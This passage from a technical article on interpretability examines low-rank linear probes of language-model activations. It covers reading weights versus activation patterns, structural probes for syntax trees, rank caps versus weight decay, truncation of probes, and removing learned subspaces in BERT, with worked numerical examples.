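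The same problem arises when ordered values lie along a curve. Let the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 sit at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), which form a U. The step from 3 to 4 is the reverse of the step from 1 to 2, so no single direction puts all four values in order. A least-squares probe with one numerical output has rank one and predicts 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5. A softmax probe with two directions separates all four values. A curve that turns back in further coordinates can require more than two directions, even though one number specifies the position along it.

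But a curve can pass through many dimensions without requiring a higher rank. The points (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) span three dimensions, yet their dot products with the single direction (1, 1, 1) are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which preserves their order. The rank therefore depends on the shape of the curve, the amount of noise and the form of the target.

### Reading weights and activation patterns

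A row of B contains the weights for combining activation coordinates into a readout, but the activations need not move in the direction of that row when the property changes. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains the difference with brain recordings, and the argument applies equally to network activations.

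Suppose one coordinate holds a signal plus a strong disturbance, x₁ = s + d, and another holds only the disturbance, x₂ = d. The best readout of the signal is x₁ − x₂. Its two weights are equally large, but the weight on x₂ only cancels the disturbance.

In another of their examples, the two classes have means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0) and share the covariance matrix

```
[  1.02  −0.30 ]
[ −0.30   0.15 ]
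```

The class means differ only in x₁, but the optimal weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the larger weight goes to x₂, which on its own contains no information about the class. Including x₂ raises the correlation between readout and label from 0.83 to 0.92 because it helps predict the noise in x₁.

An activation pattern describes how the activations vary with the readout. For the r readouts Bx, Haufe and colleagues' conversion is

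P = SBᵀ(BSBᵀ)⁻¹

where S is the covariance of the activations. (They write A for the patterns and W for the reading weights, so their A is not the class factor.) Each column of P lists how much every coordinate changes on average when one readout rises by one and the others stay fixed. In the example with equally common classes, the differences between the means add 2.25 to the variance of x₁, so S has the rows (3.27, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). Multiplying S by the weights (1, 2) gives (2.67, 0), and dividing by the variance of the readout, also 2.67, gives the pattern (1, 0).

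Regressing each activation coordinate on the r readouts gives the same P without forming the d × d matrix S. Replacing B with MB changes P to PM⁻¹, so single columns of P have meaning only after B is fixed by a choice such as the standard form. The span of the columns does not depend on that choice.

Weights and patterns are proportional if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Haufe and colleagues mention only the lack of correlation, but unequal variances also change the proportions. They add that the coordinates of real brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated. Activation coordinates are often strongly correlated too.

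For a least-squares probe with two classes, the pattern is proportional to the difference between the class means, so it includes every coordinate whose mean differs between the classes, whatever the reason. A sparsity penalty on the reading weights can keep a coordinate that only cancels noise. To find a few coordinates that contain the signal, Haufe and colleagues instead apply the penalty to the patterns, in the regression of activations on readouts.

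### Nested subspaces and individual neurons

Hernandez and Andreas asked whether the subspace for parts of speech in ELMo and BERT contains smaller subspaces for distinguishing types of nouns and types of verbs. They first found a subspace of at most ten dimensions for all 45 tags and projected the activations onto it. For the noun task, they kept the noun tags and gave all other words a single "not applicable" tag. Within the first subspace, they looked for the smallest subspace that reached 95% accuracy on this task, and within that, one for proper nouns. They did the same for verbs and present-tense verbs.

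In many layers, the noun and verb subspaces lay within the part-of-speech subspace and had roughly half as many dimensions. In BERT's layers 0, 1 and 4, however, the part-of-speech subspace contained no low-dimensional subspace that solved the noun task, so a probe can score well across all words and still lose distinctions among nouns.

The subspaces are nested because the method searches for each one inside the previous one. The fall in dimension is a finding, though the number of labels may explain part of it. The noun task has five labels, so a linear softmax probe would need at most four directions. A useful control would use four unrelated tags with similar frequencies, such as one noun tag, one verb tag and two others. If they also needed only half the dimensions, the lower dimension for nouns would not be evidence that the network groups nouns together.

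A low-dimensional subspace can involve many neurons, because a single direction can have non-zero weights on all of them. Hernandez and Andreas trained probes with ten dimensions for parts of speech and grammatical relations. Without retraining the probe, they then set BERT's activation coordinates to zero one by one, each time choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. For parts of speech, they could reduce every layer from 768 coordinates to 512 without a significant loss of accuracy. For grammatical relations, accuracy began to drop immediately. Accuracy fell faster in layers 8 and 12 than in earlier layers.

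They conclude that the subspaces need more than half of the neurons, but call this an upper bound because removing neurons one at a time can miss a smaller set that works. Retraining the probe after each removal might also lower the count, since the new probe could make better use of the remaining neurons. The procedure measures which neurons a particular probe relies on, including those it uses to cancel noise. Activation patterns would be better evidence of where the property appears.

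### Tree distances from a low-rank factor

In a softmax probe, the distances within the readout subspace depend on the choice of factors. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduces a probe whose distances are used to predict the distances between words in a dependency tree, measured as the number of links on the path between them. A companion blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Chef" and "was" are one link apart in the tree, while "store" and "was" are four links apart even though they are adjacent in the sentence.

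The structural probe has an input factor B but no class factor. It predicts the tree distance between words i and j as

‖B(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² = (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀBᵀB(xᵢ − xⱼ)

Training minimises the sum of absolute errors over all pairs of words in a sentence, divided by the square of the sentence's length. The predicted tree connects all the words through the links with the smallest total predicted distance. A separate probe predicts each word's depth in the tree as ‖Bx‖², and these depths determine the directions of the links.

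Only BᵀB affects these predictions, and *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) notes that its rank is at most r. When B has full rank, replacing B with MB leaves every distance unchanged only if M is a rotation or reflection. The relative positions of words after the projection are therefore meaningful in a way that positions in a softmax probe's subspace are not. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) adds an orthogonality constraint to the probe.

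Hewitt and Manning tested the structural probe on newspaper text, without limiting the rank at first:

| Activations | Correct links | Correct root of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None (each word linked to the next) | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo, layer 0 | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| ELMo's architecture with a random layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
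| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The random layer is the most informative baseline. It combines information from neighbouring words without having learned any syntax, and its trees are mostly chains with simple changes. In ELMo, training adds 17 points over this baseline.

They then varied the rank. Raising it beyond 64 or 128 did not further improve the accuracy of the trees, although the activations have 768 or 1,024 coordinates. They found it curious that all three models they compared needed about the same rank.

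The trees themselves may explain some of this. Suppose a verb has three dependents, each one link from the verb and two links from the others. If squared distances in the probe's space exactly match distances in the tree, the vectors from the verb to its dependents have length one and are at right angles to each other, so they need three dimensions. The same reasoning applies to every pair of links in a tree, so an exact match needs one dimension per link. A 40-word sentence has 39 links, so a probe that reproduced all its distances would need a rank of at least 39, however the network encoded syntax. An approximate match can use fewer dimensions, so 39 isn't a strict minimum for finding the right tree. Still, similar ranks in different models need not reflect a similarity between the models.

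Current work still uses the method. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* compares the predicted distance between two words across sentence constructions. It standardises the activations first, so its BᵀB is not directly comparable with one fitted to raw activations. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) also tests the polar probe, an extension that predicts the direction and grammatical type of each link.

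### Trees in reasoning models

In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for trees that a model works with while solving a problem. They described small binary trees with randomly numbered nodes, asked models for the shortest path between two nodes or through three, and recorded the activations at the node numbers in the final answer. The main trees had three or seven nodes. The models included versions of Qwen with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs to reason.

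They reduced the activations to ten principal components and trained a distance probe with two to five directions. Unlike Hewitt and Manning, they matched tree distance to ordinary Euclidean distance instead of its square. A separate ridge regression predicted depth from one direction. Both probes easily beat a baseline with shuffled nodes. In the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, they worked best at about layers 25–35 and were more accurate on problems the model had solved correctly.

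Dawes and colleagues trained on separate parts of the data and found highly similar subspaces, as measured by the mean cosine of the principal angles. With only ten components available, however, even two random five-dimensional subspaces would have a mean cosine of about 0.6.

The distance probe still worked on trees with up to 31 nodes, but the depth probe's correlation with true depth fell to 0.2–0.3. For grade-school maths problems, another language model had to infer the tree of reasoning steps. New probes in the reasoning model reached correlations of 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth.

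Researchers choose the number of directions in these probes, so that number is not evidence of the structure's dimension. Correlations rose substantially when Dawes and colleagues increased the number of principal components from 10 to 50. They acknowledge that a low-rank subspace does not fully capture the structure, and treat ten components as a setting that is easy to interpret. Tree geometry leads to the same conclusion. In a seven-node binary tree, some nodes have three neighbours, which are all two links from one another. No Euclidean space can reproduce those distances exactly, because the central node would have to be the midpoint of every pair of neighbours. Squared Euclidean distances can match the distances in the whole seven-node tree, but only with six directions.

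To test whether the model uses the subspace, Dawes and colleagues removed the five distance directions and the depth direction from the activations at layer 31. Accuracy on paths the model had solved fell about as much as when they removed the six leading principal components of its reasoning text. On the maths problems, removing the distance subspace lowered the reasoning model's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for a random subspace of equal rank.

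A simpler possible explanation for part of the distance result is that the probe tracks position in the written answer. On a shortest path, the tree distance between two nodes equals the number of steps between them in the answer, so position would be enough for pairs within one answer. This would also explain why the probe does worse when the answer is wrong, since position and tree distance then no longer match. The shuffled baseline doesn't rule this out, because shuffling also breaks the link with position. Paths through three nodes offer a way to check. A route from one leaf to its sibling and back visits the starting node twice, at points four steps apart in the text and zero apart in the tree.

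### Redundancy, correlated labels and nonlinear encoding

Redundant activations can make equally good probes look unrelated. Suppose two coordinates both equal the target, x₁ = x₂ = y. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) each predict it perfectly, but their readout subspaces are at 90° to each other. The activation pattern is (1, 1) for both. Large principal angles between two probes are therefore weak evidence that they detect different things, and activation patterns can show what the probes have in common. The problem is most serious when there are fewer examples than coordinates, because many weight matrices then fit the training data equally well, and the penalty or the random initialization determines which one training produces.

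Correlated labels can make separately stored properties appear to share a direction. Suppose a network stores two yes-or-no properties separately, with y₁ in x₁ and y₂ in x₂, both coded as +1 or −1. If the labels have a correlation of 0.9 in the dataset, a rank-one probe explains 95% of their variance. If they are uncorrelated, it explains only 50%. The network stores the properties the same way in both cases, so the low rank in the correlated data comes from the choice of examples.

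Separate probes are affected too. With independent noise of variance one added to each coordinate, the best least-squares weights are (0.37, 0.28) for y₁ and (0.28, 0.37) for y₂. These readout directions are 16° apart, although the network stores the properties at right angles. Converting the weights to patterns reduces the angle further, to 6°. The remedy is to balance the data so that each combination of labels is equally common, or at least to test the probe on examples where the labels disagree.

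Nonlinear encoding causes the opposite error, in which a probe misses structure that is present. Suppose a property is true when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and false otherwise, with all four sign combinations equally common. Both classes then have the same mean activation, so a linear probe fitted to enough data performs at chance at any rank, even though the sign of x₁x₂ determines the property. A nuclear-norm penalty of any strength would give W = 0.

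Lee and Kondor found a milder case in the Pythia models. On a task that required checking whether two words agree grammatically, a probe built around one product of two linear readouts beat a linear probe by 17–20 percentage points of AUROC. The structural probe is also not a purely linear readout, since its predictions are quadratic in the activations. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) replaces that probe's linear projection with nonlinear alternatives.

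Hernandez and Andreas take the lower accuracy of their linear probes as a sign that the low-dimensional subspaces encode linguistic features nonlinearly, though they describe the differences as small. In ELMo, linear probes matched or slightly exceeded nonlinear probes with the same number of dimensions on parts of speech, so for that task a linear readout captures about as much of the low-dimensional subspace as a small network does. Linear probes were one or two points worse on grammatical relations. The gaps were larger for dependency edges, where linear probes scored 80% and nonlinear probes 84% in layer 1, and 72% and 79% in layer 2.

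## Low-rank probes compared with unconstrained multiclass probes

A rank cap cannot lower a probe's minimum training loss. It may improve or worsen held-out performance, depending on the number of classes and examples and how much the classes have in common. The fullest comparison of linear probes with and without a cap still seems to be in an appendix to Hernandez and Andreas (2021), which covers ELMo and BERT.

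### What the cap cost on ELMo and BERT

For each task and layer, they trained one linear softmax probe on the full activation and another with its rank capped at the value they had already chosen for their nonlinear probe. The table gives the accuracy in percent without and with the cap, followed by the rank.

| Activations | Part of speech | Relation | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 0 | 93 → 93 (6) | 87 → 85 (5) | 33 → 35 (11) |
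| ELMo, layer 1 | 97 → 94 (5) | 96 → 91 (3) | 85 → 80 (13) |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 97 → 93 (6) | 96 → 91 (4) | 80 → 72 (21) |
| BERT, layer 0 | 83 → 81 (4) | 81 → 79 (6) | 46 → 50 (13) |
| BERT, layer 1 | 89 → 85 (5) | 88 → 86 (6) | 59 → 63 (17) |
| BERT, layer 4 | 90 → 88 (6) | 91 → 89 (5) | 74 → 74 (13) |
| BERT, layer 8 | 91 → 87 (7) | 92 → 89 (5) | 80 → 75 (13) |
| BERT, layer 12 | 88 → 85 (10) | 89 → 86 (6) | 73 → 72 (20) |

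Capping the rank lowers accuracy by 0 to 4 points on parts of speech and by 2 to 5 on grammatical relations. On dependency edges, the change ranges from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 8. A drop of a few points can be a large relative increase in error. In ELMo's first layer, for example, the error rate on grammatical relations rises from 4% to 9%.

Differences of a point or two may be due to chance. On the part-of-speech control task, the ELMo probes were capped at rank 256, which is no restriction with 45 classes. They still scored two points higher than the uncapped probes in layers 0 and 1, a gap that only differences in training can explain.

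At the same ranks, the linear probe is within one point of the nonlinear one on parts of speech in every layer. It trails by 1 to 4 points on relations and by 2 to 10 on edges, with the largest gap in BERT's layer 0 (50% against 60%). A slightly higher rank for the linear probe might remove most of the loss in accuracy. At rank 10, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe lost only 0.2 points on ELMo's first layer.

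In the edge task, the probe must pick a word's head from the other words in the sentence. A score of the form w·xᵢ + u·xⱼ cannot do this, because the term for word j is the same for every candidate i, so the probe would pick the same head for every word. An accuracy of 85% therefore implies that the probe multiplied the two activations, probably with a bilinear score like Hewitt and Liang's. For BERT, the full weight matrix of such a probe has about 590,000 entries and a rank of up to 768. A probe this large can overfit more easily, which may be why capping the rank raised accuracy in BERT's layers 0 and 1.

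### Bias and variance

A cap introduces bias by discarding signal and reduces variance by leaving fewer numbers to estimate. The least-squares case shows when the exchange is worthwhile. Let σ² be the noise variance of each output and q the rank of the activation matrix X. Without a cap, estimation adds σ²Kq to the expected squared error of the fitted outputs. With a cap of r, it adds about σ²r(K + q − r), provided the retained directions stand out clearly from the noise. The difference between the two is σ²(K − r)(q − r), so the cap helps roughly when

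Σ dⱼ² (over all j > r) < σ²(K − r)(q − r)

where dⱼ is again the j-th singular value of the noise-free outputs. Since only the left side grows with the number of examples, a cap below the true rank can help in a small dataset and hurt in a large one.

With 45 outputs, 1,024 activation coordinates and a rank cap of 6, the right side is about 39,700σ². The cap helps up to about 88,000 examples if the discarded directions explain 1% as much output variance as the noise does, but only up to about 8,800 if they explain 10% as much. These figures are for a comparison with an uncapped probe without weight decay, which is a weak baseline.

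The possible reduction in variance depends on the number of classes or outputs. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, the numbers of free weights are:

| Probe | Rank cap | Without cap | With cap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 classes | 1 | 8,192 | 4,097 | 2.0 |
| 28 classes | 10 | 110,592 | 41,130 | 2.7 |
| 45 classes | 6 | 180,224 | 24,804 | 7.3 |
| 4,096 numerical outputs | 64 | 16,777,216 | 520,192 | 32 |

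A rank cap saves few parameters when there are only a few classes, even if it loses no signal, and saves the most in maps with thousands of outputs. *Generalized High-Dimensional Trace Regression via Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2017) derives a similar result for the nuclear-norm penalty. With d inputs and d outputs, the error depends on roughly the rank times d instead of d².

Limiting the rank is useful only if the outputs share directions. If each of 45 outputs depended on its own direction, and all the directions were equally strong, a rank limit of 6 would discard 87% of the signal, however many examples there were.

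For classes, Bing, Li and Wegkamp (2024), in *A New Regression Lens on Multi-Class Classification*, show how to get a capped discriminant classifier from reduced-rank regression:

1. Centre the activations and fit a reduced-rank regression to the one-hot labels Y. This gives a weight matrix Wᵣ and, leaving out the intercept, fitted outputs Ŷ.
2. Compute the K × K matrix H = (YᵀY − ŶᵀŶ)/n.
3. Use H⁻¹Wᵣ as the new weight matrix. The bias of class k is log πₖ − ½μₖ·wₖ, where πₖ is the class's frequency, μₖ its mean activation and wₖ its new weight vector.

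Multiplying by H⁻¹ changes each class's weights on the directions but not the readout subspace, so the probe keeps its rank and needs no gradient descent. Bing and colleagues recommend the method when there are many classes and the matrix of discriminant directions has low rank.

Their error guarantee requires (d + K) log n to be at most a small fraction of n. With d = 4,096 coordinates and K = 45 classes, n would have to be at least 44,000 examples even if that fraction were one. They advise adding a ridge penalty for high-dimensional inputs, so a rank cap alone does not reliably make up for having too few examples.

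### When a cap cannot bind

As noted earlier, a rank cap of K − 1 or more never restricts a softmax probe with K classes. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) gives a version of this result for any linear probe that predicts the highest-scoring class, regardless of its training loss. The paper's probes predict which of 11 or 7 possible positions the relevant item occupies in a prompt, so they use at most 10 or 6 directions, respectively, in activations with at least 1,024 dimensions.

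A two-class linear probe has only one direction, so limiting its rank to one changes nothing. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) found that single directions separated reasoning from factual recall as well as a "full" probe on 1,024 coordinates, with accuracy and AUROC equal to four decimal places. The paper takes this as evidence that the distinction is not spread over several directions such as length, topic and format. But if each of those had its own direction, the full probe would use a weighted sum of the three, and the difference between the class means would include all three as well. The match shows that two ways of choosing a direction worked equally well on 400 examples, but not how many features contribute to that direction.

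Too low a rank does reduce accuracy when there are more classes. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) replaced the hidden states of Llama2-70B with low-rank approximations. On two-class tasks, even rank one sometimes preserved or improved the alignment between hidden states and labels. On three-class tasks, ranks one and two could reduce accuracy in later layers, and on a six-class task they reduced it in every layer. Two directions are enough for a linear readout of three classes, so the rank-two losses on three-class tasks probably occur because the approximation keeps the directions with the most variance rather than those that separate the classes.

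### Weight decay as a rival

Ordinary weight decay also reduces variance, and it works with any number of classes. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026) trained probes to predict a count from a model's activations. Each probe had one numerical output, so its rank was one and a rank cap could not have helped, but the best weight decay setting tested raised held-out accuracy from 63.3% to 67.1%. Stronger weight decay lowered accuracy, because the activations for neighbouring counts were close together and separating them required large weights.

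Theory also gives weight decay some support. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) lists two upper bounds on the gap between training and test performance for linear multiclass classifiers. Apart from shared factors and logarithms, one depends on the Frobenius norm of W. The other, for factored networks, depends on the square root of the smallest factor rank times the product of the factors' spectral norms. This product is never smaller than the Frobenius norm. For the centred three-class matrix in the first section, the Frobenius norm is 6.32, while the spectral norm times √2 is 8.49. Limiting the Frobenius norm, as weight decay does, therefore gives a guarantee at least as good as the rank-based one. However, both are worst-case bounds and may be a poor guide to a particular probe's errors.

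A rank cap and weight decay can be used together, and the right comparison is between a capped probe and an unconstrained probe that have both been tuned. Paris and Finn's low-rank fits, for example, often beat ridge regression on the full activations. Factoring W as AB also changes the penalty, because weight decay on A and B penalises the nuclear norm of W instead of its squared Frobenius norm. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) describes the same contrast in attention layers, where training the key and query matrices separately favours a small nuclear norm for their product. A capped probe AB and an ordinary probe W with the same weight decay therefore differ in both rank and penalty. Training AB at both rank r and rank K − 1 isolates the effect of the cap.

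Reducing the activations to a few principal components is an alternative that takes less computation. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found that using 64 components changed the AUROC of a difference-in-means probe by less than one point, and then also used 64 components for logistic and hinge-loss probes. The result may not hold for those probes. A difference-in-means probe ignores correlations between coordinates, but a logistic probe can use a low-variance coordinate to cancel noise in another, and that low-variance coordinate may lie outside the 64 components.

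### One-versus-rest stacks

Another option is to train K separate binary probes, each distinguishing one class from all the others. Together their weight vectors form a K × d matrix, with as many weights as an unconstrained softmax probe. Nothing encourages the probes to share directions, so they have no statistical advantage when classes share structure. But you can easily add a class without retraining the other probes, and the classes don't have to be mutually exclusive.

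A stack can perform badly on classes that lie between others. Suppose three equally common classes are centred at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, with the same symmetric noise. The probe for class 2 has equal numbers of negative examples on either side, so its best slope is zero, and it gives class 2 a probability of one third for every activation. The stack can still choose class 2 where the other two probabilities fall below one third. A softmax probe gives class 2 a higher probability near the middle than at the ends. Sarfati and colleagues, whose classes are ordered like this, considered both designs and used the softmax probe.

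Joint calibration can correct a stack of separately trained heads. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) trains separate one-versus-rest heads for statements that are true, false or neither. Their raw scores are not probabilities, so the study fits a small softmax regression on separate labelled examples to map the three scores to class probabilities. If C is the weight matrix of that regression and V contains the heads' weight vectors, the result is a softmax probe with W = CV. Its directions come from the separate binary tasks, and only C and the final biases are trained jointly. In the example on a line, this calibration is enough to match the softmax probe, because the scores for classes 1 and 3 each determine the position.

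### Truncating a trained W

Truncating an unconstrained probe produces a low-rank probe from a single training run. However, truncation keeps the directions with the largest weights, which are not necessarily the ones that training at rank r would find by minimizing the loss.

The earlier rare-class example shows how much the two can differ. With unlimited data, the weight vectors of the unconstrained softmax probe equal the class means, which are (−2, 0) and (2, 0) for the common classes and (0, 5) for the rare one. After centring, W has a singular value of 4.08 for the vertical direction and 2.83 for the horizontal one. Truncating W to rank one therefore keeps only the vertical direction, which does not separate the common classes.

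*LRCC* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, uses a better form of truncation. It computes the outputs of a weight matrix on real activations and keeps the leading singular directions of those outputs. *LRCC* notes that this is a special case of reduced-rank regression. The corresponding step for a softmax probe is to decompose the centred logits. In the example, the horizontal direction accounts for nearly twice as much of the logits' variance as the vertical one, because activations vary more along it.

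| Probe | Direction kept | Accuracy | Highest probability of rare class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | both | 97.7% | nearly 100% |
| Truncate W | vertical | about 50% | nearly 100% |
| Truncate the logits | horizontal | 96.7% | under 0.0001% |
| Train at rank one | horizontal | 96.7% | 7% |

Truncating the logits matches the accuracy of direct training here, but it keeps the rare class's bias, which was very low to offset that class's large weight vector. Without that vector, the class's probability is almost zero everywhere. Refitting the biases after truncation gives the same probe here as training at rank one. In general, the two methods can still differ because cross-entropy does not weight all errors equally.

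### OmniLens

The clearest test on a language model comes from OmniLens, the method in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*. A lens translates an intermediate activation into a form that the model's own output layer can read, so that researchers can see which next token the model favours partway through. OmniLens uses the translation

x ↦ (I + sBA)x + c

where s is a fixed scale and c a learned offset. (In this formula A is the r × d factor that reads the activation and B is the d × r factor.) Training minimises the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between the lens's predictions and the model's final ones. The study trained lenses of different ranks on GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 coordinates, for 1,000 steps each:

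| Rank of the learned change | Divergence, final layer | Divergence, mean of 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0760 | 1.037 |
| 4 | 0.0574 | 0.878 |
| 8 | 0.0546 | 0.799 |
| 32 | 0.0479 | 0.696 |
| 64 | 0.0431 | 0.600 |
| 128 | 0.0402 | 0.574 |
| 384 | 0.0362 | 0.539 |
| No limit | 0.0411 | 0.543 |

Truncating the unconstrained lens's learned change to rank 64 raised the final-layer divergence by 54%, to about 0.063, which was worse than a lens trained at rank 4. A lens trained at rank 64 came within 7% of the unconstrained lens. Across all layers, the average divergence of the lenses trained at rank 64 was about 10% higher than without a rank limit, and the earliest layers were the hardest to match.

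Small differences in the final layer mean little, because the unlimited lens ranged from 0.039 to 0.049 across three random seeds. The results for ranks 64 and 128 fall within that range, but the 54% increase is well outside it.

The lens trained without a rank limit learned a change of nearly full rank, so direct training at rank 64 must have found a different solution. A lens has to be accurate only on activations the model produces, and only in ways that affect the output probabilities, so very different matrices can work almost equally well. The study did not try truncating the lens's outputs, as *LRCC* does for other layers. Doing so might have closed part of the gap.

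The lens adds a rank-64 matrix to the 768 × 768 identity. The sum has rank at least 704, so the lens can still pass on information from nearly every direction. The result is therefore not evidence that 64 directions contain everything needed to predict the next token. A classification probe has no identity term, so a rank limit applies to its whole weight matrix.

### Calibration

A probe is calibrated if, among the examples to which it gives a class a probability of 7%, about 7% belong to that class, and likewise for other probabilities. A capped probe can be calibrated and still miss a class entirely. In the rare-class example, the rank-one probe is perfectly calibrated because its probabilities are correct given the only coordinate it uses. The uncapped probe is also calibrated, but it is more informative and gives most rare-class examples a probability near 100% of belonging to that class.

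A rank cap restricts a probe's full set of probabilities more than its top choice. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) argues the same about the output layers of language models. With D hidden dimensions, the matrix of log-probabilities over all contexts has rank at most D + 1. This can prevent the model from matching the true distribution, but it need not affect which token ranks first. For a probe with biases and a weight matrix capped at rank r, the corresponding limit is r + 2. A rank-5 probe for 45 tags may therefore choose the right tag but give poor probabilities to the others.

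Overfitting can also make a probe overconfident, and a rank cap does not reliably prevent this. With fewer training examples than activation coordinates, even a rank-one probe with biases can usually fit the training labels perfectly. Without weight decay, its probabilities then approach 0 and 1 as training continues. Both capped and uncapped probes therefore need a weight penalty or calibration on held-out data. Hernandez and Andreas report only accuracy, so their comparison does not show which probes were better calibrated.

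### Whether the two find the same subspace

In unpenalised reduced-rank regression, each row of B is a combination of rows of Ŵ, so the capped probe's readout subspace always lies inside the uncapped probe's, but this is not guaranteed for softmax probes.

Similar accuracy is weak evidence of similar directions. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) classified three types of failure by medical language models. In Llama-3.1-8B, learned probe weights reached 51.2% accuracy and directions built from contrasts between activations reached 51.5%, although the directions were quite different. A random control scored 34.6%. Anyone who claims that a rank cap finds a more meaningful subspace should also check that the subspace is stable, for instance by training two capped probes on separate halves of the data and comparing the principal angles between them with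 those between two uncapped probes.

### Tests on current models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the held-out accuracy of a classification probe trained at a fixed low rank with that of a tuned unconstrained softmax probe on the same activations. The closest is by Appapogu and colleagues, who compared a probe trained with a low-rank penalty to an ordinary probe truncated after training, but they scored both by steering the model, and the results were nearly equal.

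Iyer and colleagues' emotion data would suit the missing test. They trained on 70% of the comments, with weight decay but no rank cap. With 28 classes, any rank cap below 27 can constrain the probe. They also warn that an overall score does not show whether a probe can distinguish related emotions such as fear and nervousness. A low cap could merge such pairs with little effect on total accuracy, so a comparison should include recall for each class. Repeating the comparison on fractions of the training data would show whether any advantage of the cap disappears with more examples.

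## Removing and steering along the learned subspace

A probe can read a property that the network never uses. Later layers may ignore the directions that the probe reads, or may get the same information elsewhere. Hernandez and Andreas cite work by Ravichander and colleagues, who built datasets that could be solved without certain linguistic features and found that probes detected those features anyway. To find out whether a network uses a subspace, a researcher has to change the activations within it and see how the output changes.

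### Projecting out the readout subspace

The simplest change is to delete an activation's component in the readout subspace. Let B = UΣVᵀ be the singular value decomposition of the input factor, keeping only the non-zero singular values. The columns of V are then orthogonal unit vectors in activation space that span the readout subspace, and the edited activation is

x′ = x − VVᵀx

Since Bx′ = 0, the probe now makes the same prediction for every activation. For the three-class probe from the first section, whose B has the rows (1, −1, 2) and (1, 1, 0), the activation (1, 0, 0) becomes (1, −1, −1)/3, which lies along the only direction that doesn't affect the softmax output.

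The right singular vectors are correct here because B has one column per activation coordinate. Hernandez and Andreas write the same formula with the left singular vectors, but for a matrix of this shape those have only r entries and do not lie in activation space. Subtracting BᵀBx works only if the rows of B are already orthogonal unit vectors.

Deleting a component sets it to zero, which may be far from any value it normally takes, and the network could then fail simply because the activation is unusual. A gentler edit replaces the component with its average over many texts. Another option, called patching, copies in the component of a different activation x*:

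x′ = x + VVᵀ(x* − x)

Patching can show that a subspace carries particular information, because the output should change towards whatever x* encodes.

### Nouns and verbs in BERT

Hernandez and Andreas removed two subspaces from BERT's last layer. One has three dimensions and distinguishes types of verbs, and the other has four and distinguishes types of nouns. Each has less than 1% of the activation's 768 dimensions.

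They tested BERT on sentences such as "The author that the senators hurt is okay", where the verb must agree with "author" rather than the nearer noun "senators". They used three sets of 13 sentences, with each sentence in four versions with singular and plural subjects and verbs. They masked either the subject or the main verb, edited the activation at the masked position, and passed it to BERT's output layer without retraining.

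Removing the verb subspace consistently narrowed the gap in probability between the correct and incorrect verb forms but hardly affected the choice between singular and plural subjects. Removing the noun subspace impaired the choice of subject and left the choice of verb almost unchanged. The two edits are about the same size, so size alone cannot explain why each impairs a different choice.

They also added up the probability that BERT assigned to all nouns in the subject position and to all verbs in the verb position. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from 2020. INLP trains a linear classifier, projects the activations onto the directions that the classifier ignores, and repeats this on what is left until a new classifier is no more accurate than always choosing the most common label.

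| Subspace removed | Nouns in the subject position | Verbs in the verb position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Verb subspace, 3 dimensions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Noun subspace, 4 dimensions | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Verb subspace from INLP | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Noun subspace from INLP | 0.74 | 0.53 |

With the small subspaces removed, BERT still predicts a verb where one belongs but is less likely to choose the right form. INLP also makes it less likely to predict a verb at all. Hernandez and Andreas conclude that INLP is more destructive, but they do not report how many directions it removed, so the difference may come from how many directions were removed rather than which ones. Removing the small subspaces also tests only whether BERT's output depends on three particular directions, while INLP tests whether it depends on any information about verb types that a linear classifier can read.

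The edit comes after BERT's last layer, so the experiment shows only that the output layer uses these directions. It does not test whether earlier layers use part-of-speech information to identify the noun the verb should agree with.

### What a sufficient subspace leaves behind

A probe can read a property from a subspace even when other directions hold copies of the same information, as they may. If the network uses one of those copies, deleting the subspace would not affect it, so an ablation that has no effect is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the property.

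The BERT results contain a likely example. The probe for verb types also had to separate verbs from all other words, so its three-dimensional subspace was enough to tell whether a word was a verb. Removing this subspace lowered the probability of a verb only from 0.54 to 0.50, apparently because the output layer can get most of that distinction from other directions.

Even without copies in other directions, deleting a probe's reading direction can leave much of the property in place. Take the earlier example from Haufe and colleagues, in which the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0) and the best reading weights are proportional to (1, 2). If the classes are equally common and normally distributed, a new probe trained after each deletion would perform as follows:

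| Direction deleted | Accuracy of the best new linear probe |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| (1, 2), the reading weights | 90% |
| (1, 0), the difference between the class means | 50% |

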